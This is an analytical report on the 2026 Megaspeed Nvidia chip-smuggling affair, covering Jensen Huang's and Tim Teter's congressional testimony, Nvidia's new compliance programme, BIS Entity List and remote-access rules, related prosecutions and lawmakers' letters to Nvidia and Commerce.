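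The committee chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, released a redacted transcript of the interview on 4 December. Their announcement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), places the exchange on pages 14 to 16. In their description, which falls between the two earlier ones, Huang stopped repeating his denials after several follow-up questions and accepted that there was *evidence* of smuggling. In all three accounts, he gave up the claim that no diversion happens but did not concede that Megaspeed was responsible for it.

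The Republicans put more emphasis on what he could not tell them. He did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made on the company or why it had ended the sales. The chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or about one every two and a half minutes of the 11-hour interview. They accused him of "willful blindness to his role in our national security".

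That does not work as a legal charge. Forgetting a fact is not the same as deliberately avoiding it, and the chief executive of a company as large as Nvidia might well not know one customer's sales figures. His ignorance does not clear the company either, because the law generally attributes to a firm what its employees learn in the course of their work. But the gaps do weaken his assurance that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips, because he does not know what checks Nvidia made on Megaspeed.

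Huang and Teter also disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Huang testified that he did not learn of it until "quite a bit later", while Teter said the next day that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted it. Huang said the general counsel had "ultimate control" of export compliance. Teter called it a companywide effort, though he acknowledged that the compliance department reported to his legal team. Mast and Moolenaar published Teter's transcript on 7 December through the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026).

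Written messages might show who is right, but Huang told the committees that he routinely deletes his texts. Meeks says Huang has promised to keep his messages with the president and senior officials from now on. That will not recover any texts deleted in 2025, and messages between Nvidia's own executives would be more useful on this point.

Huang spoke more plainly at the Senate banking committee's public hearing on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott, the chairman. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and said it was strengthening its safeguards.

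These positions are consistent, though some coverage treated them as a reversal. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026), a news agency story from just before the hearing, presents Huang as apparently contradicting his House testimony by claiming that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to China and that Megaspeed was not diverting them. But smugglers can move Nvidia's chips without Nvidia having knowingly sold to them, and without Megaspeed being among them. Nvidia's defence has always depended on that distinction, and Huang's position would have been easier to defend had he drawn it earlier.

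### From "no evidence" to "regretfully"

In May 2025 Huang said in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He was not under oath, as the House Republicans point out, but the claim was wrong when he made it, because the New York Times and C4ADS had published evidence of diversion nine months earlier. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that same month, though Huang may have spoken before the request arrived or without hearing of it.

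His company made similar statements that year. When the AI developer Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters, an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the stories as "tall tales". In July, after the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months, Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because it supports only authorised products. In December The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said that it had seen nothing to substantiate this and that such smuggling seemed "far-fetched", but that it would pursue any tip.

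These replies mostly concern whether smuggling happens on a scale that matters. In its September 2026 comment on Aivres, Nvidia instead talked about its partners and their compliance. In December, Huang accepted that smuggling happens and argued about who is to blame. This is a real change, because a company has little reason to look for smuggling while it calls the idea far-fetched, but has to explain what it is doing about the problem once it accepts that it exists.

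Huang denies that he misled anyone. "I made statements that were truthful," he told the senators (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). Senator Elizabeth Warren had accused him in her opening remarks of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). To prove that he lied, she would need to show what he knew in May 2025. The published evidence shows that he should have known better, which is a lesser charge but still reflects badly on him, because Nvidia's defence is that it didn't know.

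### The compliance programme of 30 November

The day before the House interview, Nvidia announced what it called an expansion of its compliance programmes. Its board had already set up a standing committee to oversee national security policy and export controls in mid-November, while Huang was out of his job. The existing trade compliance and national security teams were to report to that committee and to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia sets up new National Security, Export Control Oversight Committee*.

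| Measure | What is new | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight committee | Created in mid-November | Nvidia's compliance and security teams | Nvidia's directors |
| Chief compliance officer | New post, still unfilled on 30 November | The whole company | The chief executive and the board |
| Chief security officer | Reports directly to the chief executive | Nvidia's security staff | The chief executive |
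| Vice president for global intelligence | New post, with a team of former government staff | That team | The chief executive |
| Fleet Intelligence, software that reports where chips are | Becomes compulsory for some customers | "Neoclouds" outside the US | BIS, through audits |
| Visits to customers after shipment | Nothing; Nvidia will "continue" them | Customers whose sites Nvidia visits | Nvidia |
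| Commerce's rules on remote access | Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide | Cloud customers | Unclear |

Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. The software requirement is the only measure in the programme that clearly puts a new duty on customers, and it would have applied to Megaspeed, the neocloud at the centre of the scandal. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia set no start date for the requirement and no penalty for customers that refuse, although it could presumably stop selling to them, as it did to Megaspeed.

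BIS's November rule names five countries. Nvidia's promise on remote access goes further than the law if the company will demand the same conditions of cloud companies everywhere. But Nvidia may mean only that it will obey the rule where it applies, which it must do anyway. Nvidia also said that it supports legislation to give the remote access rules a firmer legal basis, and that it trusts Congress and the administration to limit which chips go to "countries of concern" and in what quantities.

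Critics have focused on the new chief compliance officer's reporting line. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, notes that the officer was originally meant to report to a board committee. Nvidia has announced that the officer will report to both Huang and the board. But Huang probably has more influence over the officer's career than the directors do, and two House chairmen are asking whether he had Nvidia "take improper actions on behalf of Megaspeed". An officer who suspected that another customer was being favoured would have to tell Huang, who is the person most likely to have favoured it.

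In December, Huang defended himself by saying that export compliance belonged to Teter and that nobody had told him about the block at the time. The arrangement at least makes that argument harder for him to repeat, because the compliance and security chiefs report to him. The larger weakness is that Nvidia still does most of the checking itself. Apart from the BIS audits, the announced measures give no outsider a regular look at its customer checks. Mast and Moolenaar, who knew about the programme when they released Teter's transcript, still said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had kept even basic compliance systems, and called for stronger export controls.

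The programme also does little about the two routes by which C4ADS found chips reaching China, because the buyers are not neoclouds. They are buyers such as a Chinese university that gets four A100s from a regional reseller, or a trading company in Vietnam that imports a few servers and sends them on to Hong Kong. To confirm who ends up with chips sold through several resellers, as C4ADS had asked, Nvidia is offering the same customer visits as before, but it can only visit customers it knows about.

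## What the Commerce and Justice Departments did

In a joint statement on Megaspeed, released overnight on 16 and 17 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments claimed an "extremely strong track record" against chip smugglers. They said that under President Trump, prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. They also said that Commerce had raised its penalties in export cases to "new highs", an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration, and that Justice was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Nvidia says that nobody in government told it to stop selling to the company.

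On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Critics said the listing came far too late and could do little about chips Megaspeed already had. Their case is strong on the delay and fairly good on the chips.

### The enforcement figures

The US Department of Justice's statement did not name the seventeen defendants or the six investigations, so outsiders cannot easily check the number. The number is plausible, because Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, had already named six defendants in three such cases by May. But seventeen is a count of people charged. The departments gave no number of convictions, which would be a better measure of "bringing semiconductor smugglers to justice".

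The charges support the word "billions," though one case accounts for nearly all the money Gerut describes. Prosecutors put that scheme, involving servers made by Super Micro, at $2.5 billion. The next largest sum is a $170 million order that fell through. If the Super Micro case failed in court, the claim of "billions" would depend on what prosecutors allege in the investigations Gerut does not cover.

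The eighteen-fold rise in penalties is the weakest figure. The departments gave no dollar amounts and did not explain which periods they were comparing. According to Gerut, BIS announced nearly $420 million of penalties and forfeitures over chip technology going to China in the year to May 2026. In 2023, Biden's Commerce Department fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in a single case, over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Eighteen times that fine is $5.4 billion. Spread over Biden's four years, the fine comes to $75 million a year, and eighteen times that is $1.35 billion, more than three times the $420 million. Penalties for other kinds of exports would narrow the gap, but the departments seem more likely to have compared something else, such as a few selected months or the size of a typical fine.

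The penalties also have little to do with smuggled Nvidia chips. At least $347 million of the $420 million came from two cases that did not involve GPUs. BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials in February 2026 for shipping chip-making equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence Design Systems agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million after its employees transferred chip design technology to a Chinese university that the US links to nuclear and military simulations.

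The departments also credited the Megaspeed investigation to Commerce's "excellent work" under Howard Lutnick, although by their own account Commerce opened it in 2024, when Biden was president.

The administration can more credibly claim to be preparing for more enforcement. Gerut reports that Congress approved an extra $44 million for BIS to combat illicit technology exports, and that the plans include new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls. More staff could carry out more of the end-use checks that C4ADS asked for, but the shipments C4ADS found passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, so extra officers would be more useful there than in Finland.

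### Three prosecutions

In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro who served as an executive and on its board. They allege that he masterminded a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. According to Gerut, prosecutors did not name Super Micro or any of its other executives in the case, and an internal investigation was under way in May. The alleged scheme is worth about 185 times as much as the Southeast Asian shipments that C4ADS found in trade records. A conviction would therefore be much stronger evidence than C4ADS's data that the trade runs to billions of dollars.

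A case in Florida is closer in size to what C4ADS counted. Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li created a fake property company in Tampa as a front for shipping Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Prosecutors told the court that the scheme sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, nearly as many as the roughly 440 chips that the money spent on C4ADS's 50 shipments would have bought. The Justice Department says that law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 separate H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

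In the third case, the alleged smugglers seem to have failed. Prosecutors accuse Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English of conspiring to smuggle servers to China by faking end-user certificates and inventing buyers in Thailand. English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China. An unnamed company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and an attempt to order another 500 servers also failed. The following March, according to court records, Kelly drafted a pitch for new partners, and Zheng told him to delete every reference to China because such references would attract the US government's attention.

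Officers arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. As of May, prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges. C4ADS wants companies to treat compliance as a continuing duty. This case supports that view because a company's own checks appear to have blocked a very large order more than two years before the arrests.

All three cases were public months before C4ADS published *Covert Compute*, so none of them was a response to it.

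### How the Entity List rule works

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a majority of the committee can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. Any single member can therefore keep Megaspeed on the list.

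The committee needs much less evidence than a prosecutor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the standard as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS listed the seven companies on the basis of risk and did not find that they had diverted any chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS also identified no chips that had reached unauthorised users, or any sites they had passed through. Megaspeed could therefore meet this standard even if its denial of wrongdoing is true.

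Three of the companies are in Singapore: Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions. Three more, MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, are listed under Malaysia, although "PT" normally marks an Indonesian company. The seventh is Megaspeed (Thailand). *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Apex belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

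Anyone supplying one of the seven now needs a licence "for all items subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). Suppliers of AI chips may already have needed one, but the listing extends the requirement to ordinary goods, such as a replacement power supply, and to software and technology. It also limits most of the exceptions that let exporters ship without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review licence applications under a presumption of denial. BIS stresses that exporters can always apply, so the listing is not a complete ban, but few sellers are likely to think an application worth the trouble. According to Liang, BIS also regards "transactions of any nature" with a listed company as a red flag and advises US companies to be cautious. Banks and maintenance firms therefore have a reason to avoid Megaspeed even if they need no licence.

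The rule took effect on 23 November, the day BIS put it on public inspection, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026). It was officially published two days later. BIS can add companies to the Entity List without first giving notice or inviting comments, so sellers had no formal grace period to rush out orders.

### Whether the listing covers Nvidia's chips

Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, describes the listing as barring Megaspeed from US-made semiconductors, but Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. The US controls such goods through foreign direct product rules, which extend its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

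The export control specialist Chris McGuire argues that Megaspeed's listing "has ZERO effect" because Commerce left out a necessary rule of this kind. According to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026), he says Commerce applied such a rule to every other Chinese company it listed over access to AI chips. He suggests that officials either made a drafting error or deliberately weakened the listing, though he does not know why they would have weakened it.

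McGuire is probably wrong about the most powerful chips. A separate foreign direct product rule covers advanced computing items, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept its worldwide scope in November. If that rule already makes a Taiwanese-made H100 subject to the EAR wherever it goes, then "all items subject to the EAR" includes the H100. The gap would then be limited to weaker chips, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) describes it. A gaming card below the performance thresholds might still go from Taiwan to Megaspeed without a licence, but that is not very dangerous.

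McGuire also concedes that Megaspeed's suppliers already needed a licence to send it advanced chips in Malaysia, because BIS had imposed that requirement on the whole country the week before. For those chips, the listing mainly means that BIS will probably refuse licences it might otherwise have granted.

### The other BIS rules of November

That earlier rule took effect on 19 November and is much broader than the listing. In an unusual disclaimer, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

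Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the licence requirement for Singapore and the four other countries does not apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports on the shipments.

BIS also introduced a worldwide control on rented computing power. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, which BIS counts across linked data centres. That equals about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts the recommender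 systems that online shops and social media companies use.

Unlike most export controls, this one also applies to hardware that has already arrived. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so, or they "face future export restrictions". According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS has also made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals, which data-centre companies may want to dispute before comments close on 19 January 2027.

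BIS also said it may consider import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule. This threat of trade penalties differs from the sustained coordination with regional partners that C4ADS had asked for. The remaining provisions tighten the checks that chip factories must make on the designers they work for, and formally repeal the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.

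In the same month, BIS further delayed a rule that would strengthen the Entity List. Its affiliates rule of September 2025 would automatically apply the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties, but BIS suspended it for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. This probably explains why BIS named Megaspeed's subsidiaries one by one. Any subsidiary the group sets up before the rule returns will stay off the list until BIS adds it.

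| In force from | What BIS did | Consequence for Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027 | The listing does not automatically cover subsidiaries that BIS has not named |
| 19 November | Required licences for advanced chips going to five countries | Suppliers need a licence to send it new advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand |
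| 19 November | Required licences for large-scale computing for Chinese companies | It needs a licence by 17 February 2027 if it is to keep renting Alibaba more than the threshold |
| 23 November | Put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List | Suppliers need a licence for all items under US control, and BIS will probably refuse |

BIS may also have sent "is informed" letters that autumn, but the public usually learns of one only if the recipient discloses it.

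### Late, and after the chips had arrived

By the departments' own account, BIS could have listed Megaspeed much sooner. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers did an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang. If that was enough to justify handing a criminal investigation to the Justice Department, it was very probably enough to give BIS "reasonable cause to believe" there was a significant risk. Yet BIS took another 17 months to list the company. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that the company was still not on the list on 10 November, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said other departments had wanted it there "for months" (quoted in Rupar, 2026).

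Megaspeed knew about the investigation once agents visited it in June 2025, and newspapers had reported it by October. A wish to avoid alerting a suspect therefore cannot explain why investigators took no public step over the following year.

The delay was also part of a wider pause. According to a Reuters report cited in Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026), these were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), records 29 new entries that month, 19 of them in China. BIS then made no additions in any country for more than 13 months. That pause is harder to reconcile with a claim of tough enforcement than the delay over one company is, because adding a company takes only a majority vote on a modest standard of evidence, and Chinese universities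 were still buying restricted chips during those months.

The effect of the delay in listing Megaspeed depends on how many chips the company received in the meantime. If Nvidia did block the company in June or October 2025, a listing that summer could have prevented a few months of sales at most, and a listing in early 2026 would have stopped few new Nvidia chips.

By then Megaspeed had already imported most or all of its $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. The listing does not require it to return the machines or disclose where they are. Sending a restricted chip from Malaysia to China already required a licence, so the listing adds little to that control. As Liang points out, it will make spare parts harder to get, which should gradually reduce the computing power of any data centre that depends on American suppliers, but it does nothing about any server already in Shenzhen. The rule on rented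 computing could affect the installed chips sooner, because Megaspeed may have to stop serving large Chinese customers in February.

Neither measure establishes whether any chips are missing. The June 2025 inspection might have helped, but the departments have not said what the agents found. The agents inspected with Singaporean officers, whereas customs data place the hardware in Malaysia and Indonesia. Liang reports that Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. Because the company is paying for the inventory, its critics are unlikely to accept the result unless officials can check it against the machines.

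## What Congress asked of Nvidia and Commerce

Between 4 November and 4 December 2026, members of at least eight congressional committees wrote to Nvidia, the Commerce Department or both about Megaspeed and the controls on Nvidia's chips. By the end of December they had questioned Nvidia's two most important witnesses, but no Commerce official is known to have testified. Republicans still chaired every committee, so Democrats could rarely compel answers to their questions.

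| Date | Who asked | Whom | For what, and by when | Known result by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Nov | Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford (R) | Jensen Huang | Closed briefing on 18 Nov; reply by 11 Nov | Interview on 1 Dec instead |
| 11 Nov | Warren and Coons (D) | Commerce, State, White House | Preserve records; confirm by 17 Nov | No public reply |
| 12 Nov | Wyden and Neal (D) | Commerce | Preserve records; no deadline | No public reply |
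| 12 Nov | Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford (R) | Huang, Tim Teter, Jeffrey Kessler | Appear before Congress | Huang and Teter did |
| By 13 Nov | Scott (R) | Huang, Howard Lutnick | Testify in public | Huang did on 3 Dec; Lutnick agreed, then withdrew |
| By 16 Nov | Cantwell (D) | Commerce | Enforce the controls | No public reply |
| 18 Nov | Guthrie (R) | Nvidia, Commerce | Briefings by 2 Dec | Not public |
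| 19 Nov | Kamlager-Dove and Meeks (D) | Commerce | Documents and written answers by 1 Dec | No public reply |
| 1 Dec | Scott (R) | Commerce | Preserve records; list "is informed" letters; send Kessler to testify | Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick |
| 2 Dec | Wyden and Warren (D) | Nvidia | Written answers by 14 Dec | Not yet due |
| 3 Dec | Scott (R) | Huang and Nvidia's board | Preserve records; date given as 10 Dec | Not yet due |

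### The letters

In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026), the three House chairmen began with espionage, citing "recent reports" and raising Jensen Huang's dealings with Alice Huang and Nvidia's defences against foreign spies. The New York Times had reported on 29 October that officials saw Jensen Huang as the target of a Chinese spy plot. That story very probably prompted the chairmen's letter six days later, which removes the best reason for thinking that C4ADS's report prompted it.

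By 10 November, House Republicans were considering a subpoena for Huang, according to ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Two days later the chairmen wrote again, this time also to Teter and to Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS. They called the affair "a prime example" of why Congress should attach four export control bills to the NDAA, the annual defence law, as the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) records. By 17 November, Huang and Teter had agreed to transcribed interviews, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026).

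Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons told the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records. Their letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) lists the August 2025 correspondence between Teter and Kessler, papers on the transfer of the Megaspeed case to the Justice Department, and records of inventory checks in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. The inventory records may be the most valuable of these, because they could show whether any chips were missing.

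In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees, challenged the arrangement under which President Trump lets Nvidia sell H200s to China. Megaspeed was a side issue in the letter. By their account, the Taiwanese-made chips first go to the United States for a security review. The government collects a 25% tariff as they enter, and Commerce then licenses their export to China. Wyden and Neal call this an unconstitutional export tax. They also saw "a profound lack of due diligence" in how Commerce approved Chinese buyers. Their footnotes cite news reports and criminal law, but not C4ADS.

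Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed Lutnick directly. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she warned that America could not keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls". BIS blacklisted Megaspeed a week after her letter appeared, but the letter probably made little difference because Bessent was already putting pressure on Commerce.

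Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Nvidia and the Commerce Department on 18 November. He asked Nvidia for a briefing on its compliance and "the robustness and efficacy of the company's security controls", and asked Lutnick and Kessler to explain how they were applying the export laws. The committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed* bases his claim to jurisdiction on interstate commerce and supply chains. Export controls belong mainly to the Foreign Affairs Committee, which had already secured its interviews.

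House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 19 November about Nvidia's influence on the Megaspeed investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). They asked whether Nvidia had received information about the case, whether Kessler had authorised Teter to contact the investigators, and why Commerce had reportedly paused its work.

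EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) adds that Kamlager-Dove's office also sought records from Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run. The office asked whether his family's financial interests had affected his response to suspected smuggling, and said the firm held about $310 million in Nvidia shares at the end of March. That holding is weak evidence of a motive, since a large financial firm could easily hold that much stock in one of the world's most valuable companies.

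Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had invited Huang and Lutnick to testify in public, according to ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *‘We want to know why’* (2026) that both had agreed by 18 November. Lutnick then backed out. On 1 December, Scott ordered Commerce to preserve its records, summoned Kessler, and wrote that he was "prepared to compel" Lutnick to testify.

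The list of "is informed" letters that Scott requested could help test Nvidia's account. If it shows that BIS was sending letters about other suspect buyers at the time, BIS would also have to explain why it sent none about Megaspeed. Two days later Scott ordered Nvidia to preserve its records, including internal export control reviews and communications with the Justice Department, according to *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation* (Williams and Cirrone, 2026).

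### Where the parties differ

Both parties wrote to the government, but Republicans wrote to Nvidia more often than Democrats did. Four of the five Democratic letters in the table went to the government, and only the last went to Nvidia. Republicans wrote to Nvidia in five of their six letters and to Commerce officials in four.

Republicans had been less critical of Commerce before the scandal. In a letter dated 6 August, a month before C4ADS published *Covert Compute*, Moolenaar thanked Kessler for clarifying the licensing rules and urged BIS to make chipmakers check their customers properly (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He treated Commerce as an ally in disciplining the industry, but by November he wanted Kessler himself to answer questions.

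Scott is the clearest exception to the party pattern, because his committee threatened a Republican president's commerce secretary with a subpoena. House Republicans also published damaging material about Kessler. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Kessler sent Teter draft national security conditions for H200 sales to China around early 2026. Teter shared the draft with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and collected their edits. At Kessler's request, he then presented the position of these buyers, whom the conditions were meant to restrain, on a call between US agencies. The Republicans wrote in a heading that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, but they do not say in the summary whether the government accepted any of the edits.

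Democrats also criticized Nvidia. Warren told the Senate hearing that the main questions were how Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. She and Wyden also questioned Nvidia's accounts in a letter of 2 December (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about $23.6 billion of sales, or 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2% of revenue. At least $21 billion of goods therefore went elsewhere. The following year, Nvidia began to classify revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and stopped listing Singapore separately.

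The senators suspect that Nvidia wanted to hide its ties to Megaspeed. The timing fits their suspicion, because Nvidia made the change in the August–October 2025 quarter, when Teter contacted Commerce and, by his account, blocked Megaspeed. But a multinational may bill through Singapore for ordinary reasons, and the senators themselves ask whether the chips went to data centres owned by American companies.

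The lawmakers' most useful question is how much Nvidia earned from Megaspeed, broken down by product. They cite a Wall Street Journal figure of nearly $12 billion in chips between March 2024 and June 2025. Warren and Coons had cited more than $4.8 billion since June 2024, and C4ADS $4.6 billion for 2022 to 2025. These estimates cannot all measure the same thing. Huang could not recall the amount, but Nvidia can check its records.

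The parties disagree more about Trump than about Commerce. Wyden and Neal asked whether politics had influenced his approval of H200 sales. They noted that, before the approval, Huang and Nvidia had directed at least $26 million towards the president's "personal priorities", such as the White House ballroom. The timing is a reason to ask, but the letter contains no direct evidence that the money bought the decision. The Republican chairmen did not raise the matter in the public announcements of their inquiries.

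Lawmakers from both parties want to know what the government told Nvidia. Scott's request for the "is informed" letters addresses the worry that officials told the company too little, as does Warren and Coons's demand for any analysis of whether to give Nvidia's leaders a "counterintelligence defensive briefing". Kamlager-Dove and Meeks raised the opposite worry, that officials told Nvidia too much about a live investigation. Both worries could be justified if officials spoke freely in private but never sent a formal warning.

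### The replies from Commerce and Nvidia

On the charge of interference, Teter's testimony supports part of Commerce's claim that it acted "strictly by the book". According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he told Kessler about Nvidia's "strange issue" with Megaspeed, and Kessler directed him to enforcement officials, who replied that sharing information about an ongoing investigation would be "highly unusual". According to Public Trust Tracker's summary, an unnamed Commerce official gives a similar account, in which the staff declined a meeting and forwarded Teter's emails, and Kessler told them within hours to handle the case by the book.

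Kessler helped Nvidia reach the investigators, but neither account shows that the investigators told the company anything or changed their work on its behalf. Unnamed sources say that Commerce paused its work later in 2025 because the Justice Department asked it to. This is plausible because a parallel inquiry can interfere with a criminal case, but the records Democrats have requested would be better evidence than either side's statements.

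Commerce has a weaker answer to the charge that it was slow. It says it has been "aggressively enforcing its rules", but Trump, while defending Lutnick on 16 November, said he "might have delayed it". The department has not publicly answered the detailed questions from Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, though its answers were due on 1 December.

Nvidia told investors that it had changed its revenue table because customers' headquarters give "a better representation" of where its business is. Teter's interview weakened the company's claim that it had complied with the law. He indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products about a sales block, so a blocked customer might still have bought Nvidia chips from them. He also said that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling over a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips, which is almost as many chips as C4ADS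 found at Chinese universities.

### What the committees can compel

A preservation letter mainly puts the recipient on notice, so that anyone who later destroys records will find it hard to claim ignorance. It does not produce any documents. Wyden and Neal reminded Lutnick that destroying records to impede a congressional investigation can carry up to five years in prison.

A briefing is informal and usually leaves no public record. A transcribed interview is also voluntary, but a witness who knowingly lies in one can face prosecution, and the committee can compare the transcript with other evidence. The conflict between Huang's and Teter's accounts came to light in this way.

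A subpoena is an order to testify or hand over documents. If the recipient refuses, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The threat of a subpoena puts more pressure on Nvidia than on Lutnick, because Nvidia has shareholders to worry about and cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. If Lutnick refused on the grounds of executive privilege, Trump's own Justice Department would decide whether to charge him.

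*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wants to subpoena Nvidia's directors as well. On 4 December Cantwell asked that the Banking and Commerce committees hold a joint public hearing with Lutnick on the 17th (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*, 2026).

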